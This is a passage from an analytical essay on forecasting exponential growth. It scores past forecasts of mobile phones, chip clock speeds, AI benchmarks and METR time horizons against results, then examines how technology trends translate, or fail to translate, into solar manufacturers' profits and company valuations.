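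Time's *In 1980 Motorola had no idea where the phone market would be* reproduces a table from a 1980 trade magazine in which the phone maker Motorola projected 207,399 phones in ten large American markets in 2000. It is unclear from the table whether this meant subscribers, sales in that year or total sales, but the projection was much too low on any of these readings.

Cellular subscriptions had not begun to grow when the two companies made their forecasts, so neither can have erred by failing to compound that growth. The first commercial cellular network in the United States opened in Chicago in October 1983. The forecasters had to guess how large the market would become, and they may have pictured the phones of their own time. The newsletter lists bulky handsets and poor battery life among McKinsey's concerns. If they did picture those phones, their mistake was to forecast sales as if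 the product would not change, and skill with exponential growth would not have corrected it.

McCaw made a fortune from cellular licences without needing a better forecast. The licences then cost about $4.50 for each person in the area they covered. He used AT&T's own data to project cash flows, persuaded bankers that the licences were worth far more, and borrowed heavily to buy them. By 1992 his company had two million subscribers, more than twice as many as AT&T had projected the whole country would have in 2000. The next year AT&T agreed to buy the company for $11.5 billion.

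### The end of rising clock speeds

A processor's clock speed is the number of cycles it completes each second. Intel sold a 66-megahertz Pentium in 1993 and a 3.8-gigahertz Pentium 4 in 2004, so the speed of its fastest chips doubled about every two years. Anyone who correctly compounded that trend for another 20 years would have expected nearly 4,000 gigahertz in 2024, but Intel's fastest desktop chip that year reached 6.2 gigahertz.

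The trend broke because of heat. A transistor's power use is roughly proportional to its capacitance (the charge it stores per volt) times the square of the voltage times the clock speed. For decades, each new generation of chips shortened transistors to about 0.7 times their previous length. Capacitance and voltage fell by the same proportion, and clock speed could rise 1.4-fold. Power per transistor therefore fell to 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4, or about half, of its previous value. Twice as many transistors fitted into the same area, so the heat from each square millimetre stayed the same.

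In the mid-2000s, engineers could no longer reduce the voltage this way, because too much current leaked through transistors that were meant to be off. Without that reduction, power per transistor stays about the same, and the heat from each square millimetre doubles with every generation. Manufacturers largely stopped raising clock speeds and put several processor cores on each chip instead.

Here the forecaster who compounds the growth rate correctly makes the largest error, because that rate stopped applying. The choice of measure also mattered, since someone who forecast transistor counts from the same data would have done well.

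Transistor counts were still rising in 2025 and 2026, though the rate depends on whether one counts per package or per piece of silicon. Nvidia's main AI chip had 80 billion transistors in 2022, and its Rubin chip for 2026 has 336 billion, a doubling time of just under two years, in line with Moore's law. Rubin combines two large pieces of silicon in one package, while the 2022 chip used one. The count per piece therefore grew by at most a factor of 2.1 in four years, about half the per-package rate.

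Density, the number of transistors in a given area, is also improving more slowly than it once did. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC began volume production of its "2-nanometre" chips in late 2025. By TSMC's own figures, these chips hold about 15% more transistors in the same area than the previous generation and use 25% to 30% less power at the same speed. Energy efficiency and the number of transistors per package are still improving substantially, but clock speed has almost stopped rising.

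### Which trends people remember

People retell the solar and mobile phone stories because those technologies succeeded. Forecasts for products that failed could hardly have been too low, and those that were too high make duller stories.

Forecasts that are right on average can look too low if you check them only against technologies that kept growing. Suppose ten technologies all grow 40% a year for five years, then five stop growing and five continue at the same rate. By year ten, the five that continued have each grown 29-fold and the others 5.4-fold, an average of about 17-fold. A forecaster who can't tell which will stop, and so predicts 17-fold growth for all ten, is right on average. But the forecast is 41% too low for each technology that kept growing, and about three times the actual figure for each that stopped. Someone who looks only at the technologies that kept growing will conclude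 that the forecaster doesn't understand exponential growth.

Larger datasets reduce this problem but don't remove it. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 of their 66 technologies because the full record showed no clear improvement. The 13 included nuclear electricity, crude oil, ethanol from Brazil and gas pipelines. A forecaster working partway through the period couldn't have known which ones to drop. Their results therefore measure how predictable costs are for technologies that improved overall, and a forecaster also has to account for the risk that a technology won't improve.

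Lafond and colleagues found that their results held when they removed half of the technologies at random. This shows that no small group of technologies was responsible, but it can't show the effect of technologies missing from the dataset. They acknowledge that the dataset probably has "a strong sample bias", because its series come from published studies of experience curves. Many of the chemicals come from a single book that the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972. Researchers who study falling costs have little reason to collect data on a product whose costs never fell, or one that disappeared after three years.

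Steven Schnaars's review of old technology forecasts, which Gardner used to argue for trend damping, suffers less from this problem because it started from forecasts rather than from successful technologies. But to get a proper base rate, someone would need to list promising technologies before their fate is known and then follow all of them, including those that vanish. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 technologies, a fifth of their collection, and the share without lasting improvement would probably be higher in a list made in advance.

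## Forecasts of AI progress compared with results

Since 2022, several groups have collected forecasts of AI progress and later compared them with the results. AI is in one respect a better test than solar power or mobile phones, because the questions were recorded before anyone knew the answers.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Around the end of 2024, AI Digest, which publishes a newsletter about AI, ran a survey inviting people to forecast how AI would do in 2025. Half the survey was about benchmarks, standard sets of test problems. Epoch AI, a research group, worked with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to analyse the 421 responses.

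| Benchmark | Tasks | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Machine learning research | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing real software problems | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |

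On RE-Bench, a score of 0 is the performance of the code the AI starts with, and 1 is the level human experts reached. Two of the survey's starting scores jumped because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open.

The median forecast was very close on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, too high on SWE-Bench Verified, and too low on Cybench and OSWorld. The FrontierMath forecast was close partly by luck, since the median was about 30% below the eventual result before o3 and about 10% above it afterwards. The OSWorld comparison is also less reliable because an update in July 2025 changed most of the tasks.

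A few dozen people explained their Cybench forecasts. Some said the tasks were hard but did not extend the trend in scores. Many expected companies to avoid publishing high scores, since these might suggest that a model could help with cyberattacks. These forecasters misjudged what companies would disclose, which is a different error from misjudging exponential growth.

Respondents argued that companies train their models to do well on SWE-Bench Verified, and that scores climb quickly in the middle of an S-curve. Epoch AI thought these arguments were sound and was puzzled that scores stopped near 81%. In its own tests, all the models together had solved only 87% of the problems.

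The respondents were an unusual group of forecasters. AI Digest found most of them through social media and its newsletter. Of the 421, 73% had some professional or academic experience of AI, though most of those had five years or less. Half the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. They tended to predict higher benchmark scores than the other half, but were no more accurate.

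Some respondents also gave a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. Depending on the benchmark, 70% to 87% of the ranges contained it, so these people judged their own uncertainty fairly well. They did worse on the survey's question about AI companies' revenue, where the median forecast was about half the true figure.

### Superforecasters and domain experts

Other groups did much worse on AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews a 2022 tournament with 169 participants. They included experts in the questions' subjects and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The table shows the probabilities they gave to what later happened.

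| What happened | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions in many school and university subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

An event with a 2.3% chance sometimes happens, so one such surprise doesn't prove a forecaster wrong. Four surprises in the same direction are stronger evidence of poor forecasting, but they are not four independent tests, because much the same progress in language models contributed to all of them.

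Participants in the same tournament also made large errors in the other direction, overestimating progress in climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would capture 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts' was 600,000. The actual amount was 10,000 tonnes, so the forecasts were 32 and 60 times too high. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the superforecasters had forecast $4.50 and the experts $3.50. A general tendency to underestimate exponential progress would not explain these errors.

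By the time of the review, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on these, and individuals in neither group beat a rule that simply extended the current trend. The median of all the forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts, but it didn't beat the rule either. However, the rule had an advantage because many of the questions were about things that change slowly.

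### Todd's scoring of 18 months of forecasts

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts by several groups with progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI researchers also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders mostly overestimated it.

Many of the numbers come from the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which Todd joined in August 2025. Todd forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, higher than most of the panel's forecasts. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. Todd's forecast of 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, was also well above average, but AI passed 50% a year early.

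The use of AI at work also grew faster than most of the panel expected. By the end of 2025, people were using AI for 5.7% of work tasks, while the typical forecast was 4%. But Todd and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output. Three of Todd's forecasts fell within the ranges Todd had given, and the other two were much too low.

The largest error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an unsolved problem of the kind on the Millennium Prize list, whose problems each carry a $1 million reward. Their median answer was about 2054. AI appears to have solved one in September 2026. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) reports that in November a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, solved another by proving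 the Riemann hypothesis. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027.

Todd's rule of thumb for company leaders is that what they said would happen in six months took six to 18. He calls this only a little too optimistic. That is true of the dates, but if a quantity doubles every four months, a forecast that comes true a year late was eight times too high on its target date. An unsigned tracker, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), gives a harsher assessment. It lists three forecasts for 2025 as misses: Dario Amodei said AI would write 90% of code, Elon Musk said it would be smarter than any human, and Sam Altman said AI agents would join the workforce.

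Todd scored the forecasts in October, although several were for the end of 2026, and this also biases the comparison toward finding forecasts that were too low. A forecast that AI has already passed was certainly too low, but nobody can call a forecast too high until its deadline. Early scoring can't explain errors as large as the one on FrontierMath, however.

### Why percentage scores cannot grow exponentially

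Todd blames part of the error on treating a rise from 10% to 12% as the same size as one from 2% to 4%, when the second is a doubling. But a percentage score that starts at 2% can double only five times, to 64%, before another doubling would take it past 100%.

Such scores are better measured as odds, the number of problems solved for each one not solved. The odds are 1 at a score of 50% and about 10 at 91%, and they have no upper limit. If the odds grow tenfold every year, a score that starts at 1% rises to 9%, 50%, 91% and then 99%. The odds grow exponentially, but the score follows an S-curve. Extending the first year's gain of 8 points would badly underestimate the next two years, and extending the third year's gain of 41 points would predict a score above 100%.

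On FrontierMath, the odds of a correct answer grew at a roughly steady rate. They rose about 34-fold between the start of the AI Digest survey, when the top score was 2%, and the end of 2025, when it was 40.7%. By September 2026 they had risen roughly another 23-fold. The odds also depend on a benchmark's mix of easy and hard problems, so there is no reason to expect steady growth on every test.

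Once models score close to 100% on a benchmark, researchers replace it with a harder one. Scores on the old and new tests aren't comparable, as Understanding AI points out, so they don't form a single series that one could extend for a decade.

Computing power has no such ceiling, and at least one early forecast of it did well. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, wrote the scenario *What 2026 Looks Like*. It forecast that the largest training run of 2024 would use about 5 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) counts this among his correct forecasts.

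### METR's time horizon

The best-known unbounded measure of AI ability comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR rates tasks by how long they take a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. The horizon measures the person's working time, not the AI's, which is usually much shorter.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. The model then tries each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which one can write as

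chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ˢ)

where t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon, and s controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve gives 80%. As METR (2026) notes in a list of the method's limitations, the 80% figure is therefore not a fully independent measurement.

Estimates of how fast the horizon doubles depend on the period and the set of tasks.

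| Period | Source | Doubling time | Growth factor per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run average, as of August 2025 | Greenblatt | 210 days | 3.3 |
| 2024 | Greenblatt | 185 days | 3.9 |
| January to August 2025 | Greenblatt | 135 days | 6.5 |
| Since 2024, old tasks | METR, January 2026 | 109 days | 10 |
| Since 2024, new tasks | METR, January 2026 | 89 days | 17 |

The first three figures come from Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, and the last two from METR (2026), which changed its set of tasks that month. The difference between doubling times of 109 and 89 days is within the margin of error, but over a year the first gives tenfold growth and the second 17-fold. Even someone who compounds perfectly therefore can't forecast the horizon precisely.

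Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because METR has few long tasks. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were reporting in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. According to Williams, their update put the doubling time since 2024 at three to four months.

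METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons are growing is more reliable than its estimates of their length in hours. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the figures, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling times changed by less than 10%, but a consistent error in the human times could make every horizon too high or too low by a factor of 2.3.

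Some doublings of AI's time horizon are also harder than others. Using data from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This might make some earlier progress look more impressive than it was, but not the growth in 2026, which began from about five hours.

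### How forecasts of the time horizon fared

Some people expected faster progress than occurred. Greenblatt thought there were reasonable arguments for an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. GPT-5, which OpenAI released that month, reached about 2 hours and 17 minutes.

Forecasts for 2026 were mostly too low. Most of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel expected the 80% horizon to reach three hours by the end of the year, but it did so in April. Todd's forecast of six hours looked on course in October.

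Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the AI Digest survey and now works at METR, gives the clearest account of a missed forecast in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). In January, the best model had a 50% horizon of about five hours. The horizon had been doubling slightly less than twice a year, which implied a little under 20 hours by December. Cotra raised this to 24 hours in case growth had sped up, and gave an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. After Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February, Cotra raised the year-end guess to more than 100 hours.

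Cotra's error was expecting too low a growth rate. It was not exponential growth bias, because the forecast was above what the expected growth compounds to. For the horizon to grow from 5 to 100 hours in a year, it must double about every 2.8 months, roughly half the time Cotra had assumed. But METR can't measure such long horizons reliably, so the 100 hours is an informed guess, and nobody has properly scored the original forecast.

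### Forecasters' revisions in 2026

The AI Futures Project has published the most detailed revisions. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) shortened the assumed doubling time for METR's horizon from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5. At that rate, the horizon would grow between 250-fold and 500-fold in three years, instead of about 90-fold. Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of the shorter doubling time and partly because he reduced the 80% horizon such an AI would need from three years of human work to one.

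Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) hardly changed their forecast dates in August. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, they acknowledged that nobody knows what time horizon would be enough to automate coding, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made their large revision in November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, after METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and that AI caused roughly 80% of the acceleration. The update converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up was less than 4% under the most aggressive of the group's own models. The group now expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless companies or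 governments deliberately slow down.

This revision depends on evidence that outsiders can't check. Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative, and METR said that much of it had several plausible interpretations. METR would not have been surprised by a true speed-up anywhere from 1.3x to 3x.

The same group's best-known scenario, *AI 2027*, had forecast progress that was too fast. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised this figure to about 75%, but in November they estimated that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario.

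### What explains the misses

Some forecasters didn't extend the trend at all, as with Cybench. Others extended a trend that turned out to be too slow. Todd's forecasts were often halfway between the growth rate before 2024 and the faster one since, because in early 2025 it was unclear which would continue. This trend damping was a reasonable choice at the time. Damping the carbon capture forecasts in the 2022 tournament would have worked very well.

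Exponential growth bias in the strict sense is hard to find in these records. Most of the forecasts looked only a year or two ahead, and many predicted percentage scores. Todd came closest to admitting linear thinking, in a remark about misreading such scores. The bias could have influenced superforecasters or the public, but the published results don't include the growth rates they had in mind.

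A general expectation that large changes are rare may also have lowered some forecasts. Williams defends this expectation as a reason to doubt that AI will soon transform the world, but grants that those who expected rapid progress have forecast AI's capabilities more accurately. Someone can doubt that AI will soon transform the world and still expect it to do well on a mathematics test. The superforecasters who gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold medal in mathematics may have let their doubts about a transformation lower that forecast, though the review doesn't give their reasons.

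What benchmarks measure is a separate question. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style projections with data from inside OpenAI and Google on how AI handles real research tasks. For the same models, the projected 80% horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. By Naam's numbers, the companies' own estimates were only about 12 and 9 minutes, respectively. But some of the real tasks may have been impossible, and if more than a fifth were, no model could succeed on 80% of them.

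AI is probably less useful for real work than its benchmark scores suggest, though the size of the gap is uncertain. METR says its own tasks are cleaner than most paid work, and that AI does worse on messier ones. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees. So a forecaster could predict every benchmark score correctly and still be wrong about how useful AI will be.

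### How representative the record is

Researchers build benchmarks for abilities they expect AI to gain, so a list of benchmark questions may overrepresent areas of rapid progress. Outside those areas, the errors are more mixed. Respondents to the AI Digest survey expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, and about 0.6% did. Nardo found that Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario was much more accurate about technology than about politics and culture. The AI Forecast Ledger has the opposite problem because it collects "the loudest public predictions", which are likely to be too bold.

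Hindsight also affects who gets attention. People now quote the forecasters who expected fast progress, some of whom will have been right by luck. The AI Digest survey guards against this because it kept everyone's answers, and its more bullish respondents had no advantage. The 2022 tournament also kept everyone's forecasts, and those about AI were clearly too low. Surveying the same people repeatedly would help further. In 2026, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel began asking members to update an earlier forecast, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

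### Those who expect a longer wait

Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has long argued that full automation is much further off than the AI Futures Project thinks. Epoch AI says they disagree largely about how much benchmarks reveal about progress towards full automation, so high scores alone would not necessarily change Erdil's mind. Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026.

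Erdil also gave about a 20% chance that AI would improve itself rapidly and surpass every human expert before 2029. Lifland and colleagues gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually everything before 2028. These forecasts are closer together than their headline dates. The next two years may not settle which is better, because Lifland and colleagues also gave a 35% to 65% chance that no such AI will exist at the start of 2028.

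## From a technology's growth to a company's revenue and value

The third premise of the argument, that the revenue and value of some companies follow an exponential technology trend, can fail even when the technology forecast is correct. For it to hold, better technology has to make a product cheaper or more useful, and people have to buy enough more of it that revenue rises even if the price falls. The company then has to keep some of that revenue as profit, and its shareholders gain only if profits turn out larger than investors already expected.

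### How much more a company must sell when prices fall

Revenue is the price P times the quantity sold Q. If the price falls to 1/a of what it was and the quantity grows b-fold, the new revenue is

(P/a) × (b × Q) = (b/a) × P × Q

so revenue rises only if b is larger than a. A company that halves its price has to sell more than twice as much, and one that cuts its price by 90% has to sell more than ten times as much.

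In the historical solar data that Lafond and colleagues used, module prices fell about 11% a year while cumulative production grew about 37% a year. If yearly sales volume grew as fast as cumulative production, the industry's revenue grew about 22% a year (0.89 × 1.37 ≈ 1.22), or about 7-fold over ten years. Someone who assumed that revenue would grow as fast as production would have predicted 23-fold growth.

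The elasticity of demand, ε, measures how strongly buyers respond to price. If ε is constant, each halving of the price multiplies the quantity sold by 2^ε and revenue by 2^(ε − 1), so revenue grows as the price falls if ε is above 1 and shrinks if ε is below 1. According to Moore's 2003 speech, the chip industry's revenue grew 80-fold over 35 years while the number of transistors shipped grew 300 million-fold, which implies an ε of about 1.3. At that elasticity, each time the price of a transistor halved, the industry sold about 2.4 times as many and took in 22% more revenue. But this calculation attributes all the growth in demand to cheaper transistors. Some of it came from a larger and richer world economy, so the true elasticity was probably lower.

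Elasticity can also change. The first price cuts may open up new uses for a product, while later ones reach people who already have as much of it as they want. A single company, unlike its industry, can gain a lot of customers by undercutting its rivals, but only until they cut their prices too.

### Solar manufacturers' losses

Solar manufacturers have lost money while the world installed more solar power than ever. pv magazine's *Solar approaches 3 TW, but the industry faces new challenges* (2026) reports that module prices in China fell by more than 60% from their early 2023 levels. After a 60% price cut, manufacturers have to sell 2.5 times as much to keep their revenue level. The amount of solar power added worldwide each year grew about 29% a year between 2018 and 2025. At that pace, a 2.5-fold increase takes more than three and a half years, which is longer than prices took to fall.

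JinkoSolar, one of the largest solar module manufacturers, shipped 7.3% fewer modules in 2025 than the year before, but its revenue fell 20%, to $9.37 billion, according to PV Tech's *JinkoSolar’s profitability deteriorates as annual module shipments decline*. Its revenue per module shipped therefore fell by roughly 14%, though the revenue figure includes other products.

Profit is more fragile than revenue because it depends on the gap between the price and the cost of each unit, C:

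profit = Q × (P − C)

If competition pushes the price down by the same percentage as technology lowers the cost, the gap between them shrinks by that percentage too. If the price falls below the cost, every extra sale adds to the loss. In 2025 LONGi, another of the largest manufacturers, shipped 86.6 GW of modules with a gross margin of 0.8%, according to pv magazine's *Chinese PV Industry Brief* (2026). For every hundred yuan of revenue, it had less than one yuan left after paying the direct costs of its products, and it lost nine yuan after its other expenses. According to pv magazine, LONGi made a profit of 10.75 billion yuan in 2023 and lost 8.62 billion yuan in 2024, when its revenue fell 36%.

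The rest of the industry did little better. The ten largest solar manufacturers lost $4.5 billion in 2024, according to IEA's *Recent trends*. CSIS's *China's Solar Industry Is in Upheaval* reports that the five largest Chinese manufacturers cut their workforce by more than 30% that year, and that more than 40 smaller firms went bankrupt, left the market or were bought.

Technological progress was only one reason prices fell so far. *资金博弈光伏周期底部，三季度主产业链亏损逾300亿* (魏, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, traces the slump to factories that manufacturers had been building rapidly since 2020. New capacity kept coming online after growth in installations had slowed. While the International Energy Agency was underestimating solar power, manufacturers seem to have overestimated it, building for growth that did not last.

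Solar panel sales also stopped rising despite low prices. China added 315 GW of solar capacity in 2025, but its additions in April 2026 were 79% lower than a year earlier, according to Patel (2026) in *Chart*. The comparison exaggerates the decline, because installations were unusually high in the first half of 2025. Still, cheaper panels do little to relieve a crowded electricity grid. IEA PVPS's *Snapshot 2026* (2026) finds that the main obstacles to new solar power are shifting from the cost of modules to the difficulty of integrating them into the grid.

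Some of the money went to companies elsewhere in the industry. 魏 added up the results of 99 listed Chinese solar companies for the first three quarters of 2026. The 22 that make the main products, from raw silicon to finished modules, together lost 31.4 billion yuan. Yet 56 of the 99 made a profit, and the whole group lost only about 1 billion yuan. The most profitable was Sungrow, known for its inverters, which convert a panel's output into the current the grid uses. So an investor who correctly predicted the rise of solar power still had to choose the right part of the industry.

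Share prices reflect the same problem. By early November 2026, JinkoSolar's Chinese-listed shares had fallen 68% since the end of 2022, even though the world's solar output more than doubled between 2022 and 2025.

These losses may not be permanent. Many of the large manufacturers lost less in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and those that survive could earn good profits once enough factories have closed. LONGi's profit in 2023 shows that producers can make money from the technology when supply is tight. But the timing of profits and losses depended on how many factories the industry had built, which nobody could have inferred from the cost trend.

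### How value depends on the length of growth

Even a company that keeps its profits can be a poor investment if buyers pay too much for it. The standard way to value a company is to add up the cash it will produce in future, counting later cash for less. This method, discounted cash flow, gives today's value as

V = C₁/(1 + r) + C₂/(1 + r)² + C₃/(1 + r)³ + …

Here Cₜ is the cash left for the owners in year t after the company has paid its costs and made its investments. The discount rate r is the yearly return investors require. At 10%, $100 received in ten years is worth about $39 today.

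Suppose a company has revenue of $10 billion, which triples every year for a few years and then stays level forever. It spends everything it earns while it grows, and afterwards keeps 20% of its revenue as cash. At a discount rate of 10%, a level stream of cash is worth ten times the yearly amount, so when growth stops the company is worth twice its yearly revenue. The last column shows that value discounted to the present.

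| Years of tripling | Revenue when growth stops | Value today |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $90 billion | $149 billion |
| 3 | $270 billion | $406 billion |
| 4 | $810 billion | $1,106 billion |

Misjudging how long the growth lasts by one year changes the final revenue by a factor of 3 and today's value by a factor of 2.7. Other errors matter much less. If the company keeps 15% of its revenue instead of 20%, it is worth a quarter less. A discount rate of 8% instead of 10% raises the value in the middle row by about a third.

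In the earlier S-curve example, an analyst who underestimates a market tenfold will expect a company that began by tripling every year to slow down about two years too soon. In this table, two years is the difference between $149 billion and $1.1 trillion.

One can also work backwards from a share price to the earnings growth needed to justify it. Chan, Karceski and Lakonishok (2003), in *The Level and Persistence of Growth Rates*, consider a share priced at 100 times the company's yearly earnings, as shares making up about 12% of the American stock market's value were at the end of 1999. They suppose that the price-to-earnings ratio eventually falls to a more normal 20 and that investors want a return of 10% a year. If the fall takes ten years, earnings have to grow 29.2% a year, which multiplies them by 13. The same price also fits earnings growth of 14.7% a year, still a healthy rate,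 for 38 years, so one can't tell from the price alone which path investors expect.

### Average outcomes and likely outcomes

Nobody knows in advance how long growth will last, so a careful valuation averages over the possibilities. The average can be much higher than the likely result. Suppose that each year the company's revenue either triples or stays the same, with equal probability. After four years, the possibilities are:

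| Years in which revenue tripled | Revenue | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10 billion | 6% |
| 1 | $30 billion | 25% |
| 2 | $90 billion | 38% |
| 3 | $270 billion | 25% |
| 4 | $810 billion | 6% |

The most likely revenue, which is also the median, is $90 billion. The average is $160 billion, but the company has only a 31% chance of exceeding it. The average is higher than the median because growth compounds. Revenue can't fall below zero, but a run of fast growth adds hundreds of billions of dollars.

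An analyst who forecasts $90 billion and an investor who bases a valuation on $160 billion may therefore agree completely about the company. This also makes forecasts harder to score. If analysts forecast averages, most of their forecasts will be too high even if the analysts are unbiased. If they forecast medians, about half will be too high and half too low, but the forecasts for a large group of companies will add up to less than the group's actual revenue.

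In *Hidden skewness*, Ensthaler, Nottmeyer and colleagues (2016) tested whether people understand this. They asked students at the Technical University of Berlin to name the most likely final value of an asset that starts at 100 and, in each of 12 periods, gains 70% or loses 60% with equal probability. For each student, the experimenters then simulated 100 final values and paid a €20 bonus if at least one was within 1 of the student's answer.

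The average of +70% and −60% is +5%, so the asset's average value grows 5% a period, from 100 to 180 over the 12 periods. But a gain of 70% and a loss of 60% leave only 68% of the starting amount, since 1.7 × 0.4 is 0.68. The most likely combination is six gains and six losses, in any order. Multiplying 100 by 0.68 six times leaves 9.9, which is also the median final value. About 81% of the possible sequences end at 42 or less. The luckiest 2% end above 3,000 and account for more than half of the average.

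Most of the students (87%) answered too high, and half answered more than 120, over 12 times the correct value. Ensthaler and colleagues attribute this to linearisation. Someone who adds 5% of the starting value twelve times gets 160 and sees no reason why the likely result should differ from the average.

The same mistake makes people too pessimistic about steadier growth. Another asset gained either 80% or 10% in each period. Its most likely final value was 6,025, which 89% of the students underestimated. Adding the average gain each period, without compounding, gives only 640. When the gains were 7.5% or 2.5%, the students' answers were not clearly too high or too low.

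| Possible changes per period | Most likely final value | Value from linearisation | Students' usual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| +70% or −60% | 9.9 | 160 | Too high (87%) |
| +40% or −30% | 89 | 160 | Too high (70%) |
| +7.5% or +2.5% | 179 | 160 | None that was clear |
| +80% or +10% | 6,025 | 640 | Too low (89%) |

For a company whose sales might soar or collapse, exponential growth bias can therefore make forecasts too high instead of too low.

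Practice did not help much. In a second experiment, 68 students answered questions about the first asset's median in five rounds, seeing a sample result after each one. In the last round, 86% still gave answers that were too high. Another group of 60 received an extra page that worked through the first two periods, and 70% answered correctly straight away. But the page also listed the students' chances of winning each bet, so they could have answered correctly without understanding why.

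Real companies' growth isn't decided by coin tosses, and few companies are as volatile as an asset that loses 60% of its value half the time. But Ensthaler and colleagues found the same error in a more realistic case, a fund that triples each day's change in the German stock market. Students who estimated the fund's value after 2,000 trading days overestimated the median and underestimated the range of possible results.

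### How rarely companies keep growing fast

Chan and colleagues measured how long growth usually lasts, using American listed companies from 1951 to 1998. In an average year, their sample had about 2,900 companies, of which 1,265 still existed ten years later. The median survivor's sales grew 10.2% a year. A tenth of the survivors grew sales by more than 18% a year, enough to multiply them by about 5 in a decade. Only 2% grew sales by more than 27.6% a year, enough to multiply them by about 11.

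A company whose sales doubled every two years, the pace of Moore's law, would grow 41% a year. About 2% of companies kept up that pace for five years, and far fewer for ten. Among large companies, growing 22% a year over ten years was enough to reach the top 2%. So even very successful companies usually grow much more slowly than the fastest-improving technologies.

Chan and colleagues calculated growth per share and assumed that shareholders reinvest their dividends, which raises the growth rates of companies that pay them. But a young company that doubled its revenue by doubling its number of shares would show no growth. The figures also leave out companies that disappeared, which probably makes the typical growth rate look too high, since companies that lasted five years but not ten grew more slowly than those that lasted all ten.

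They also tested whether fast growth continues. Each year they checked which companies had grown faster than the median company, then counted those that did so for several years in a row. If growth in one year were unrelated to growth in the next, half of the companies would beat the median for one year, a quarter for two years in a row, and so on.

| Years in a row above the median | Sales | Profit | Expected by chance |
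|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.9% | 12.2% | 12.5% |
| 5 | 6.3% | 3.0% | 3.1% |
| 10 | 0.9% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

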